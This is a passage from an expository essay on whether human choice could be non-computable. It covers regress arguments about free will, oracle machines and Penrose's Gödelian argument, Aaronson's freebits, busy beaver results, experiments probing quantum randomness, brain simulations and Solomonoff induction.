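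Alternatively, a person might settle the result, so that it only looks like chance. The result would then depend on what the person wants, as it would if a non-physical mind steered quantum events, and quantum theory's account of it as pure chance would be wrong. A theory on which people control such results therefore needs something other than chance to settle them.

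## The regress objection: what settles the choices of a non-computational decider

Some people think human choices come from a non-computational decider, which settles what a person does without following computable rules or choosing at random. It might be a soul or a special process in the brain.

The philosopher Galen Strawson describes the sort of moment that makes this idea attractive. You are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake, and on the steps of the shop someone is collecting for Oxfam. It seems completely up to you whether to give. Suppose that a decider in you settles the matter. We can then ask what settles the decider's choice, and the regress objection is that there is no good answer:

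1. Either something settles what the decider chooses, or nothing does.
2. If nothing does, the choice is chance.
3. If something does, it is either a rule or a further decider.
4. If it is a rule, a computer could follow it, so the choice is computable after all.
5. If it is a further decider, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on forever.
6. So no decider can settle a choice in a way that is neither computable nor chance.

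The claim that a computer could follow any rule is false, so the argument fails as stated. But most of what makes it troubling does not depend on that claim, and philosophers used similar arguments long before computers existed.

### Willing to will

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that being free means being able to do what you will. He denied that the will itself could be free, because a man "can no more say he will will, than he will will will" (quoted in Yeomans 2006, *Thomas Reid and Some Regress Arguments*).

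In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used a regress argument against the theory that every voluntary movement results from a "volition", a mental act that converts a wish into a movement. On that theory, a man pulls a trigger voluntarily if a volition made his finger move. Ryle asked whether the volition was voluntary too. If the man couldn't help having it, it is absurd to call the shot voluntary. If the volition was voluntary, the theory implies that another volition caused it, another caused that one, and so on without end.

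A defender of volitions could say that the word "voluntary" does not apply to them. Ryle answered that "wicked" and "virtuous" would then presumably not apply either, which is a problem for anyone who introduced volitions to explain why people deserve blame. Replacing volitions with ordinary choices does not help, because if choosing is itself voluntary, the person must have chosen to choose.

Ryle thought we could do without volitions. Suppose a boy ties a granny knot when he should have tied a reef knot. To decide whether it was his fault, we find out whether he had learned to tie reef knots and usually got them right, and whether anything forced him to tie the wrong knot or numbed his fingers. We don't need to know about a hidden event in his mind. Ryle also called it "silly" to look for freedom in laws of nature that allow exceptions. A billiards player does not want the balls to move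 at random, because then the game would involve no skill.

Ryle's regress refutes any theory on which an act is voluntary only if an earlier voluntary act caused it. Someone who believes in a non-computational decider could reject that condition and say that the decider's choices are free without any earlier choice causing them. They then have to explain why those choices belong to the person more than a reflex does.

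### Responsibility for what one is like

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues about this kind of ownership roughly as follows. If you give the ten pounds for a reason, you do so because of what you are like, perhaps because you care more about hungry strangers than about cake. To be ultimately responsible for giving, you must therefore be responsible for caring in that way, which means you must have consciously chosen to be like that. But you could make that choice only if you already had values to guide it, such as a wish to be generous. To be responsible for the choice, you must have chosen those values too, guided by still earlier ones, so you would have to complete an infinite series of choices.

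Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that how they try to change, and how well they succeed, depends on what they were like before. Chance does not make people responsible either, because if a random event made you generous, you are not responsible for being generous. He means a very strong kind of responsibility, one that would make it at least intelligible for eternal punishment in hell to be just.

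This argument has no premise about computation, so it applies equally whether a person's values lead to a choice through a computable process, an oracle or a soul. A soul that gives to charity because it is generous did not create its own generosity, any more than a brain did.

One could reply that responsibility does not require people to have created themselves. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that some of our common-sense ideas support this requirement and others contradict it, and that Strawson's argument is unsound. If Hartman is right, people can be responsible for acting on a character they did not choose, even if their brains are entirely computable. Rejecting Strawson's requirement therefore gives us no reason to posit a non-computational decider.

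### A rule that no program can follow

The regress objection assumes that if a rule settles a choice, a computer could work out the choice. Oracles and Penrose's imaginary universe are counterexamples. In Penrose's universe, each state fixes the next, but no Turing machine can always predict the next state.

Copeland finds the same assumption in the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus. Fodor wrote that a Turing machine can carry out any mental process that we can define as an operation on symbols. But an oracle for the halting problem also operates on symbols, and the problem defines exactly which answer it should return in each case.

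A decider's choices could therefore be neither computable nor random. Suppose all the situations a person might ever face are numbered, and in situation *n* the person gives money if the *n*th program halts and keeps it if the program runs forever. Nothing is left to chance, but if there is no limit to the number of situations, no Turing machine can predict every choice.

However, the person in this example is no more in charge than someone who follows a computable rule. They did not choose the rule, and it fixes what they do. It is also a bizarre rule, since whether a program halts has nothing to do with whether Oxfam deserves the money. A more sensible non-computable rule could take account of the person's reasons, but so could a computable one.

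To see how little non-computability adds, suppose that someone has an oracle in their brain. They will face only finitely many situations in their life, so a table like Maudlin's could store all the oracle's answers. If the table replaced the oracle, the person would make the same choice in every situation they could meet. If the choices were their own before, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be afterward. We can suppose that the person was born with the table, since one installed by a surgeon might seem less a part of them.

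Penrose acknowledges this problem in his 1996 reply to critics, where he notes that many people who dislike the idea that a computer program determines their choices would be just as unhappy with any other mathematical scheme that did so. He thinks a sophisticated enough non-computable theory might be compatible with our feeling of free will, but he prefers to wait and see what the theory is, and he is unsure of his own views on free will. This is a reasonable attitude to an unknown theory, but if the theory did make room for free will, it would have to do so through some feature other than non-computability.

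### Surprising Laplace's demon

Stuart Doyle (2022), in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, offers a different way to combine fixed choices with freedom. He starts from the common view that people are free only if they could have done otherwise. He thinks that asking whether they could do otherwise makes no sense at the moment of choice, because there is not yet an action to depart from. He thinks the sensible question is whether they can do something other than what the best possible predictor expects. He takes this predictor to be Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and can analyse them all.

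Doyle grants that the world may be deterministic but argues that people could still surprise the demon, because their behaviour is undecidable in the way a Turing machine's is. He relies on a 2019 analysis by Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues, who identified three features that give a system this capacity: the ability to treat its own program as data, potential access to unlimited memory, and the ability to carry out negation. Doyle thinks humans have all three.

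But some questions about the future of an ordinary computer with unlimited memory are undecidable too, and the demon could still predict what the computer will do at any given moment by simulating it up to that moment. Undecidability affects only questions about an unlimited future, so it doesn't prevent the demon from predicting whether you will give money to Oxfam at noon tomorrow.

Doyle has a better argument, which doesn't need undecidability. An apple is red although none of its carbon atoms are, so we should not look for the colour at the scale of atoms. He thinks that looking for a will among molecules is the same mistake, and that people cause their own actions at the scale where people exist. Many philosophers would accept this as a description of what we mean by "my choice", but it would also be true of a person whose brain was entirely computable.

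### The halting problem for oracle machines

Anyone who posits a non-computational decider on the basis of Gödel's theorem risks a separate regress, because a Turing machine with an oracle for the halting problem has a halting problem of its own, which it cannot solve.

The oracle determines whether any ordinary program halts, but it does not do this for programs that consult the oracle. Suppose one of these oracle programs, E, could always determine whether an oracle program halts on a given input. We can number the oracle programs like ordinary ones and use E to build an oracle program that does the opposite of what E predicts for it, just as we built D from H in the proof for ordinary programs. E's prediction for that program would be wrong, so E cannot exist.

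The proof does not depend on which questions the oracle can answer, so it works for every oracle.

Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, illustrate the limits of a halting oracle. With the oracle, we can find out whether there is a pair above a million by asking whether a program that searches for one ever halts. To find out whether there are infinitely many pairs, we could ask the same question about every starting point. If the pairs run out, we will eventually reach a starting point with no pair above it, but if they don't, we will go on asking forever. There may be a cleverer way to settle this question, but no program with a halting oracle can determine, for every program, whether that program would go on finding examples forever.

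We can imagine a stronger oracle that solves the halting problem for these oracle machines. Copeland calls a machine with the original oracle a first-order machine and one with the stronger oracle a second-order machine. Solving the halting problem for second-order machines takes a third-order machine, and so on. The sequence continues past every finite order, because even a machine that combined the oracles of all finite orders couldn't solve its own halting problem.

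### Penrose's "alarming" conclusion

Penrose argued that mathematicians do not use an algorithm. For any program P that is never wrong, he reasoned, we can see that another program, P*, never halts, but P cannot establish this.

Now let P be an oracle machine meant to determine whether oracle machines halt. We can build P* from it as before, and P* never halts and P gives no answer. If this reasoning showed that mathematicians are not Turing machines, it would also show that they are not Turing machines with a halting oracle. So anyone who puts an oracle in the brain because of this argument has the same reason to think the oracle is not enough.

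In section 7.9 of *Shadows of the Mind*, in a passage Copeland quotes, Penrose accepts that his arguments apply to oracle machines "almost without change" and calls the conclusion "rather alarming". It suggests that physicists must look for a theory beyond every computable level of oracle machine. He says he would not blame readers who decided at this point that his argument had lost all credibility. Two years later, in his reply to critics, he repeated the conclusion and said that even those levels did not seem to be the limit.

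In the book, he also hints at a way out. People need not be able to solve the halting problem in every case, so perhaps the physical laws he is looking for are not equivalent to any oracle machine but "just different". Copeland tries to make sense of this by suggesting that the physics of the mind might be exactly as hard as a problem that lies between the computable ones and the halting problem. A result from the 1950s shows that such problems exist. No Turing machine can solve them, but an oracle for one of them would not let a machine solve the halting problem.

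Copeland then shows that this does not help Penrose. Turing machines given an oracle for any one intermediate problem still have a halting problem that none of them can solve, so Penrose's argument would show that mathematicians surpass these machines as well.

One could try to stop the regress at the first level by saying that people have infallible insight into ordinary programs but only fallible opinions about oracle machines. This position is consistent. Penrose describes a reasoner that is certain only about which ordinary programs run forever, and he notes that one could set similar limits at higher levels. But it would be odd for human insight to end at the first level, because the proof about oracle machines is no harder to follow than Turing's original, and we seem to understand both in the same way.

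So if Penrose keeps the premise that mathematicians know their own methods to be reliable, no oracle is strong enough to explain them. If he gives up that premise, which Chalmers and others reject, his argument does not rule out ordinary Turing machines, and there is no longer a reason to posit even the weakest oracle.

A non-physical mind would face the same difficulty, because the proof does not depend on what the oracle is made of. If Lucas's reasoning showed that no machine could be a model of his mind, it would also show that no machine assisted by an oracle-like soul could be one.

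### Agents as causes

Other defenders of free will answer the regress objection without appealing to logic or mathematics. They say that even if nothing beforehand settles a choice, it need not be chance, because the person settles it. This view is called agent causation because, on this view, the agent causes the choice, rather than an event or state inside the agent.

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, defended a view of this kind. Yeomans explains that Reid thought every power to do something is also a power not to do it, so if I have the power to give the money, I also have the power not to give it. My decision is an effect, so either I or something else must have caused it. If I caused it, I decided freely.

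Reid argued that Hobbes's regress assumes what it is supposed to prove, because talk of willing to will is absurd only if being free always means doing what one wills. Reid thought that people use "free" in at least three ways. A prisoner is not free because of walls, and a citizen is not free where the law imposes a duty. In the third sense, the one that matters here, people are free when nothing other than the person makes them decide as they do. This freedom doesn't require an earlier act of will.

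Reid also considered the common saying that nothing is in our power unless it depends on our will, which seems to imply that the will is in our power only if it depends on a further will. He replied that the saying leaves an exception for the will unstated, just as people who say that all things depend on God do not mean that God does too.

This is a coherent way to stop the regress, and it challenges the claim that whatever is not settled beforehand is chance. But it is hard to say what the agent adds. Suppose that, with exactly the same thoughts, feelings and values, you could either give the money or buy the cake. You cause the decision either way, but nothing about you beforehand explains why you chose one rather than the other, just as nothing does in the quantum choice between tea and coffee.

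Reid gave an important role to long-term decisions, which he called "general fixed purposes". If you resolved years ago to help whenever someone asked, that would explain why you gave today. But we would then have to explain why you made the resolution, and Strawson's regress begins there. Yeomans thinks that Reid can answer Strawson as well, because Strawson's argument relies on ideas about freedom and explanation that Reid need not accept. For instance, Reid could deny that explaining a free decision means showing why the person could not have decided differently. We can explain the gift by your sympathy for hungry people and the cake by your appetite, even if nothing explains why you acted on one motive rather than the other.

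Whether this is good enough depends on what one expects from an explanation. But agent causation doesn't support the claim that minds do something non-computable, because it is a theory about where choices come from and leaves open whether a Turing machine could match the pattern of those choices. A person who freely gave to every collector they met would have a computable record, like the coin that always happens to land heads.

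### Uncertainty without probabilities

Aaronson, one of Penrose's critics, has proposed another way for a choice to be neither determined nor random, at least to anyone trying to predict it. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he agrees that ordinary quantum chance is no help. A radioactive atom is not free, and a "free will" that obeyed exact statistical laws would be "sorry and pathetic". If a robot used radioactive decays to make some of its decisions, and we replaced the decays with a good computer imitation, nobody would think it had lost its free will.

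But he thinks the usual argument overlooks the difference between an event that is random and one that is merely not determined by known facts. We do not know whether the last digit of the Dow Jones average three weeks from now will be even, but nearly everyone would put the probability at a half. We also do not know whether humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years, and reasonable people would not agree on a probability. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

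Programmers treat random numbers and user input differently. A bug that crashes a program only when a random number generator produces 3456 will rarely matter, but one that crashes it only when a user types 3456 may be serious, because some user may need to enter that number.

Some statisticians and philosophers reply that Knightian uncertainty is just a failure to finish the calculation. They argue that anyone who has to bet on alien contact will accept some odds and refuse others, which reveals a probability. Aaronson answers that a rational person may refuse both sides of a bet. And even if everyone assigns probabilities, people may assign different ones, with nothing to show whose are correct.

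### Where the uncertainty could come from

Better information might remove our ignorance about the stock market or aliens. Aaronson is looking for ignorance that no technology could remove, and he suggests the state of the universe at the Big Bang as a possible source. The laws of physics describe how that state develops, but no known law determines what it was.

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one destroys it. Some qubits from the early universe might therefore have reached us unmeasured, in which case nobody could know even the probabilities of what they will do. Aaronson calls these qubits "freebits".

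A freebit must have a history that leads back to the early universe with no large object in between that a predictor could measure without disturbing it. Suppose light from a laser has an odd bias that nobody can explain. If the cause turns out to be a slow drift in the laser, a predictor could have inspected the laser beforehand, so the light contains no freebits. This is true even if freebits caused the drift, because the laser is such an object.

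The best candidates Aaronson finds are photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. But they were released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so someone would have to explain how freebits survived until then. They also do not reach deep mines, which would implausibly imply that people lack freedom there.

A freebit would also have to affect what someone does. Aaronson imagines a photon that disturbs a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that make neurons fire. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and the effect spreads until the person decides differently. This would need to happen quickly enough to matter, perhaps within 30 seconds. It would also need to have few effects outside the brain, because a predictor could use those to learn about the photon. Aaronson regards whether these conditions hold as an open question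 for neuroscience and physics. If they don't, the proposal is false.

### What freebits could not establish

Aaronson thinks the brain makes the decisions and freebits only prevent outsiders from predicting them. If freebits made the decisions, he notes, we would not need complicated brains, only antennae to receive signals from the Big Bang.

Aaronson considers the following objection the most serious. Suppose an AI program can converse like a person, and when it can't choose between two equally good options, it breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. Suppose also that nobody can assign probabilities to the gerbil's movements. The AI is then as unpredictable as Aaronson thinks people may be. If someone disconnects the box, anyone with a copy of the program can predict the AI again. It seems absurd that the gerbil should give the AI its freedom, and just as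 absurd that a freebit inside a skull should give a person theirs.

Aaronson answers that the gerbil is a separate part that anyone could swap for another without changing the program. In a brain, the source of unpredictability might be so mixed up with the processes of thought that nobody could replace it without changing the person. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, since thinking may happen at a far larger scale than the one at which quantum states resist copying. Even if the two are inseparable, that shows only that the person can't be copied, not that the unpredictable part makes their decisions any better.

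Aaronson does not claim to have shown that people have free will, or even that freebits exist. He thinks Knightian unpredictability is necessary for free will but does not say it is sufficient. He also separates "free" from "will". Physics might one day show whether human choices are unpredictable in his sense. But whatever the evidence, a sceptic could say the real decider was God, the universe or a demon impersonating you, and Aaronson considers that question outside science.

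His proposal therefore answers a different question from the one in the regress objection. A freebit has some quantum state, and that state and the laws of physics settle the probabilities of what you will do, even if nobody can ever find out what the state is. Freebits would instead change whether anyone else could predict you, and Aaronson thinks Lucas and Penrose should have focused on that question. If you have an AI's code, you can show that it is following a program by checking that its answers match the code's predictions, without using Gödel's theorem. He argues that what matters is whether other people could ever know the program.

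He does explore one way the person might settle the state of the freebits, which he takes from the philosopher Carl Hoefer and the physicist Cristi Stoica. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time. We usually explain later states by earlier ones, but Hoefer suggests that we may start from our own choices and use them to explain parts of the past. On this view, because you gave the money, a photon years earlier had whatever state was needed to lead to that choice.

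Aaronson adds restrictions to avoid paradoxes. A present choice can explain only facts about undisturbed quantum states, not facts that a measuring device could have recorded at the time without disturbing anything. So today's choice could not be the reason that the dinosaurs died out. Each fact about an undisturbed state can have only one such explanation.

This would answer the question of what settles a choice, if one can accept explanations that run backwards in time. Aaronson describes himself as sceptical of the overall picture. This answer also does not require a non-computational decider. Hoefer considers his view compatible even with a complete, deterministic physics, whose equations could all be computable.

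## What evidence could show that a process is not computable

Measurements alone could not show that a natural process does something no Turing machine could simulate, because people only ever have finite records. A program can store any finite record and print it back, so any measurements people make will be consistent with a computable process.

No finite record of measurements, however long, can prove that a process is computable or that it isn't. Whether an infinite sequence is computable doesn't depend on its first billion digits, because a program can store those and compute the rest if the rest is computable. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* that a quantum device could print a billion zeros and its full output could still be non-computable. However, a short program that keeps predicting new measurements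 correctly is good evidence that a process is computable.

We could reasonably conclude that a process is non-computable if this followed from a theory with strong independent support, even if we could not measure it directly. Scientists accept many things that they cannot measure directly. For example, measurement cannot show that the diagonal of a square is an irrational multiple of its side, since every measurement also fits some fraction, but we believe it because it follows from geometry.

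### Testing a supposed oracle

Suppose someone finds a box that instantly answers "halts" or "never halts" when given any program, and claims it is an oracle for the halting problem. If the program does stop, running it for long enough will confirm a correct "halts" or expose a wrong "never halts". If it never stops, running it can't confirm a correct "never halts" or expose a wrong "halts", because we can't tell whether it is about to stop.

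Sometimes a proof can settle the matter. The busy beaver function counts strokes, but a related function, S(*n*), gives the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with *n* states can take on a blank tape before halting. Any such machine still running after S(*n*) steps will run forever. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved that S(4) is 107, predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved it in 2024, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how.

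There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines. Skipping redundant ones left 181,385,789, and the collaborators had to show whether each one halts. They wrote programs that each settle a large family of machines, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern just by watching it run. The proof assistant Coq checked the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean in July 2026, and the translation was complete by the end of that month.

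We could now ask the box about all 181,385,789 machines. A single wrong answer would show that it is not an oracle, but a perfect score would not show that it is one, because a laptop could also get every answer right by running each machine for 47,176,870 steps and answering "never halts" if it is still going. The same is true of any other set of questions with proved answers, because a program can search for the proofs.

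### Where the known answers run out

Nobody knows S(6). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 six-state machines, or 608 if equivalent machines count as one, were still undecided on 30 October 2026 after running for at least 10¹³ steps each.

For some six-state machines, even a correct answer of "halts" cannot be checked by running the machine. A tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2²)), equals 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. Blanchard and colleagues report that S(6) is greater than a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. One six-state machine is known to halt after at least that many steps, but only because people could work out its behaviour without simulating every step.

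One of the undecided machines is called Antihydra. Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that finding S(6) requires settling whether this machine halts, which seems to be beyond any known mathematical technique. In effect, Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, to give 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers are about equally common, this becomes less and less likely as the list grows. Researchers are therefore almost sure that Antihydra never halts, though they have no proof, so they would learn little about the box if it gave the same answer.

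The box could be more useful for famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample and halts if it finds one, so a halting oracle would settle the conjecture at once.

For some machines, the standard axioms of mathematics can't confirm the right answer. In an October 2026 Mathstodon post, theHigherGeometer pointed to a 230-state machine that halts if and only if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. We would need stronger axioms to confirm the box's answer, and we might trust those less.

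Suppose the box answered hundreds of open questions and later proofs confirmed every answer. We still could not tell from this record whether it held an oracle or just a very good computer mathematician, because AI systems running on ordinary chips have also solved problems that had been open for decades. We would learn more by opening the box. If it worked by sending signals from outside a black hole, and physicists had strong evidence for the theory of how it did this, we would have a reason to believe even the answers that nobody could check.

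The six-state machines also test human insight. Each is short enough to write on a postcard, so if people could reliably see whether a program halts, they should be able to decide the remaining 1,303 quite quickly. In practice, they make progress by writing programs and proofs, increasingly with help from AI. Penrose could answer that he means what human understanding could achieve in principle, but there is no sign here that anyone's mind works as an oracle.

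### Looking for non-computability in quantum bits

Quantum theory might seem to offer a better opportunity, because it implies that an ideal quantum coin, tossed forever, would almost certainly produce a non-computable sequence. Several groups have looked for traces of this by comparing bits from quantum devices with pseudo-random bits, which look random but come from an ordinary program.

It is difficult to show that a process is not computable, because a computable process can pass statistical tests of randomness. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, imagine a device that prints the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. Its output would pass all the standard tests, although a short program generates it.

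Calude and colleagues (2010) took ten strings of 2³² bits, about 4.3 billion, from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices that fire photons at a half-silvered mirror. One of these was a commercial product called Quantis and the other belonged to a research group in Vienna. The other three sources were the mathematical programs Mathematica and Maple and the binary digits of π. The researchers applied five tests:

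- **Short patterns.** They counted how evenly patterns of one to five bits occurred. The quantum strings were between 3.5 and 8 times as uneven as the computable ones.
- **Random walk.** They moved up a step for every 1 and down a step for every 0, and measured the distance between the highest and lowest points. The average was 211,300 steps for Quantis and 152,900 for Vienna, and between 82,120 and 125,300 for the computable sources.
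- **Repetition.** A method that looks for repeated symbols separated Quantis from the other four sources.
- **Entropy.** A measure of how much information each string carries showed no significant differences.
- **Primality.** They used the bits to test whether numbers are prime, and again found no significant differences.

Calude and colleagues regard the differences as evidence that quantum randomness is non-computable. But in the tests that separated the sources most clearly, the quantum bits differed by being *less* like the tosses of a fair coin. In a random walk of 2³² fair tosses, the highest and lowest points are on average about 105,000 steps apart, close to the results for the computable sources. If the coin landed heads 50.002% of the time, the walk would drift about 170,000 steps from its starting point. Tiny faults in the devices could therefore produce differences of this size,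 and a program can easily imitate a slightly unfair coin.

A primality test might show a difference between quantum random bits and pseudo-random bits, which are computable. To find out whether a large number is prime, one can pick smaller numbers at random and use each in a quick check. If the large number is not prime, at least half of the possible picks will reveal this. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that the verdict is certain to be right if the picks come from a long enough string that no much shorter program can print. A short program can print any long stretch of a pseudo-random sequence, so pseudo-random bits might do worse. Calude and colleagues tried the test on 246,683 numbers that are especially easy to mistake for primes, but the quantum bits performed no better than pseudo-random ones.

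Abbott and colleagues developed this idea into four tests. They took quantum bits from a device designed so that the strengthened version of Kochen and Specker's theorem applies to it, and compared 80 strings of 2²⁶ bits from this device with 80 from each of five computable sources. Only the fourth test found differences that might have been related to computability, and they were unsure what these meant. The differences disappeared when they swapped the 0s and 1s. This swap doesn't change whether a sequence is computable, so the differences probably had another cause.

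Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the tests with strings 25 times as long. They compared two quantum devices with four pseudo-random programs and found no difference that pointed to non-computability.

Their study also shows how insensitive the tests are. One of the quantum devices had produced only 6.4 million bits, so the researchers cut these into 100 pieces of 64,000 bits and repeated each piece more than 26,000 times to reach the required length. A program not much longer than the piece can print the resulting string. The tests were supposed to detect this, but two of the four detected nothing unusual.

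Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023), in *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, built an improved device to generate 100 billion bits, and report that their experiment shows non-computability with statistical significance. Yet they explain that no statistical test can establish non-computability, because changing finitely many bits never affects whether a sequence is computable. A difference from pseudo-random bits could come from the hardware, which typically identified the three states of its quantum system correctly only 95%, 88% and 78% of the time.

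Agüero Trejo and colleagues give a more modest reason for doing such experiments. The proof of non-computability depends on physical assumptions that might be wrong, and experiments can help check whether a device behaves as the theory predicts. One of these assumptions is the doubtful principle discussed earlier, that measurements with computable results must have had definite values beforehand. Without that principle, the output is still almost certain to be non-computable, and the evidence for this is all the evidence for quantum theory.

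### What a brain would have to show

For a brain, the evidence would presumably be that simulations keep getting something wrong, but simulations can also go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as chance. Suppose researchers show an animal the same picture 100 times, and one of its neurons fires 20 times on average, typically varying by about 4 from one showing to the next. Even a perfect model would typically miss by about 4. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's errors with the variation between repeated recordings from the same brain, and only error beyond that variation needs an explanation.

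The usual explanation is that the model leaves something out. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, showing which neurons connect to which but not how strongly. A 2024 diagram covers an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation based on the fly diagram. Every simulated neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they reach a threshold. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions tested. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. The wiring did not show how each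 type of cell behaves, so they adjusted the unknown values until the model could detect motion in videos. Its predictions about individual cell types then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

These are striking results for such simple models, but they cover a small part of what flies do. Shiu's model leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons, differences in how individual neurons respond, and the chemicals that change the behaviour of whole circuits. Any of these omissions could explain its mistakes, so the mistakes aren't evidence for non-computable physics. Its successes don't rule out such physics either, since a rare or slight non-computable influence could go unnoticed.

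If a model's errors keep shrinking as researchers add chemistry and finer structure, missing detail is the likely cause. If the errors stop shrinking while still larger than the variation between recordings, the model probably lacks something important, but the missing factor could be computable. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turned 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted, even after they allowed for the pull of the other planets. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity, and a computer can predict the orbit from that theory's equations too.

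A persistent error in brain simulations would be evidence for new physics or biology, but showing that the process responsible was non-computable would require a theory of that process. The theory would have to identify where in the brain the process acts and make correct predictions that computable theories do not. Detecting the kind of collapse that Penrose proposes, or the bias at synapses that Eccles proposed, would not be enough, since either could be computable.

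### Reasoners who consider only computable hypotheses

How easily evidence could persuade us also depends on which hypotheses we consider. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. It halves a program's weight for each extra binary digit in its length and drops any program that makes a wrong prediction.

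Suppose this reasoner watches an oracle give correct answers about whether program 1, program 2 and so on halt. After a million answers, some fairly short program will fit them all. It needs to contain little more than the count of those programs that halt, which takes 20 binary digits. It runs all million programs side by side until that many have stopped, then prints "halts" for those and "never halts" for the rest. This would take an extremely long time, but Solomonoff's method ignores running time.

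The reasoner would also predict the oracle's answers surprisingly well. Suppose the counting program has 1,000 digits, plus the 20 for the number, so its starting weight is 1/2¹⁰²⁰. The reasoner always predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it, so each time it is wrong, it drops at least half of the remaining weight. It never drops the counting program's weight, because that program gets all of the first million answers right. The reasoner can therefore make at most 1,020 mistakes in the first million answers and, by the same argument, at most 1,030 in the first billion.

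Yet it would never conclude that it faced an oracle, because that hypothesis is not on its list. The program that fitted the first million answers will eventually fail, and a slightly longer one will take its place. Whatever the evidence, the reasoner's best explanation is always a computable one. (The ideal reasoner is not itself computable, since it has to know which of its programs will ever produce a prediction.)

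Scientists are not restricted in this way, since Penrose and others have proposed non-computable laws. But physicists mostly work with equations they can calculate predictions from, so the computability of their best theories is weaker evidence that nature is computable than it may seem. Stronger evidence comes from how those theories perform. The equations for electromagnetism have stayed the same length for more than a century while correctly predicting a vast number of new measurements, whereas computable hypotheses about an oracle keep failing and have to be replaced by longer ones. Quantum chance is the exception, because a program that prints a record of a million quantum coin tosses usually needs about a million digits, compared with 1,020 for the counting program.

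A reasoner could add to its list the hypothesis that the box is an oracle. Each time the number of answers doubled, the best rival program would need about one more binary digit and its weight would halve, so the oracle hypothesis would eventually outweigh every rival. But to check the hypothesis against the answers, the reasoner has to know which programs really halt. It can therefore use only questions that someone has already settled, and on those a program that searches for proofs would do just as well as an oracle.
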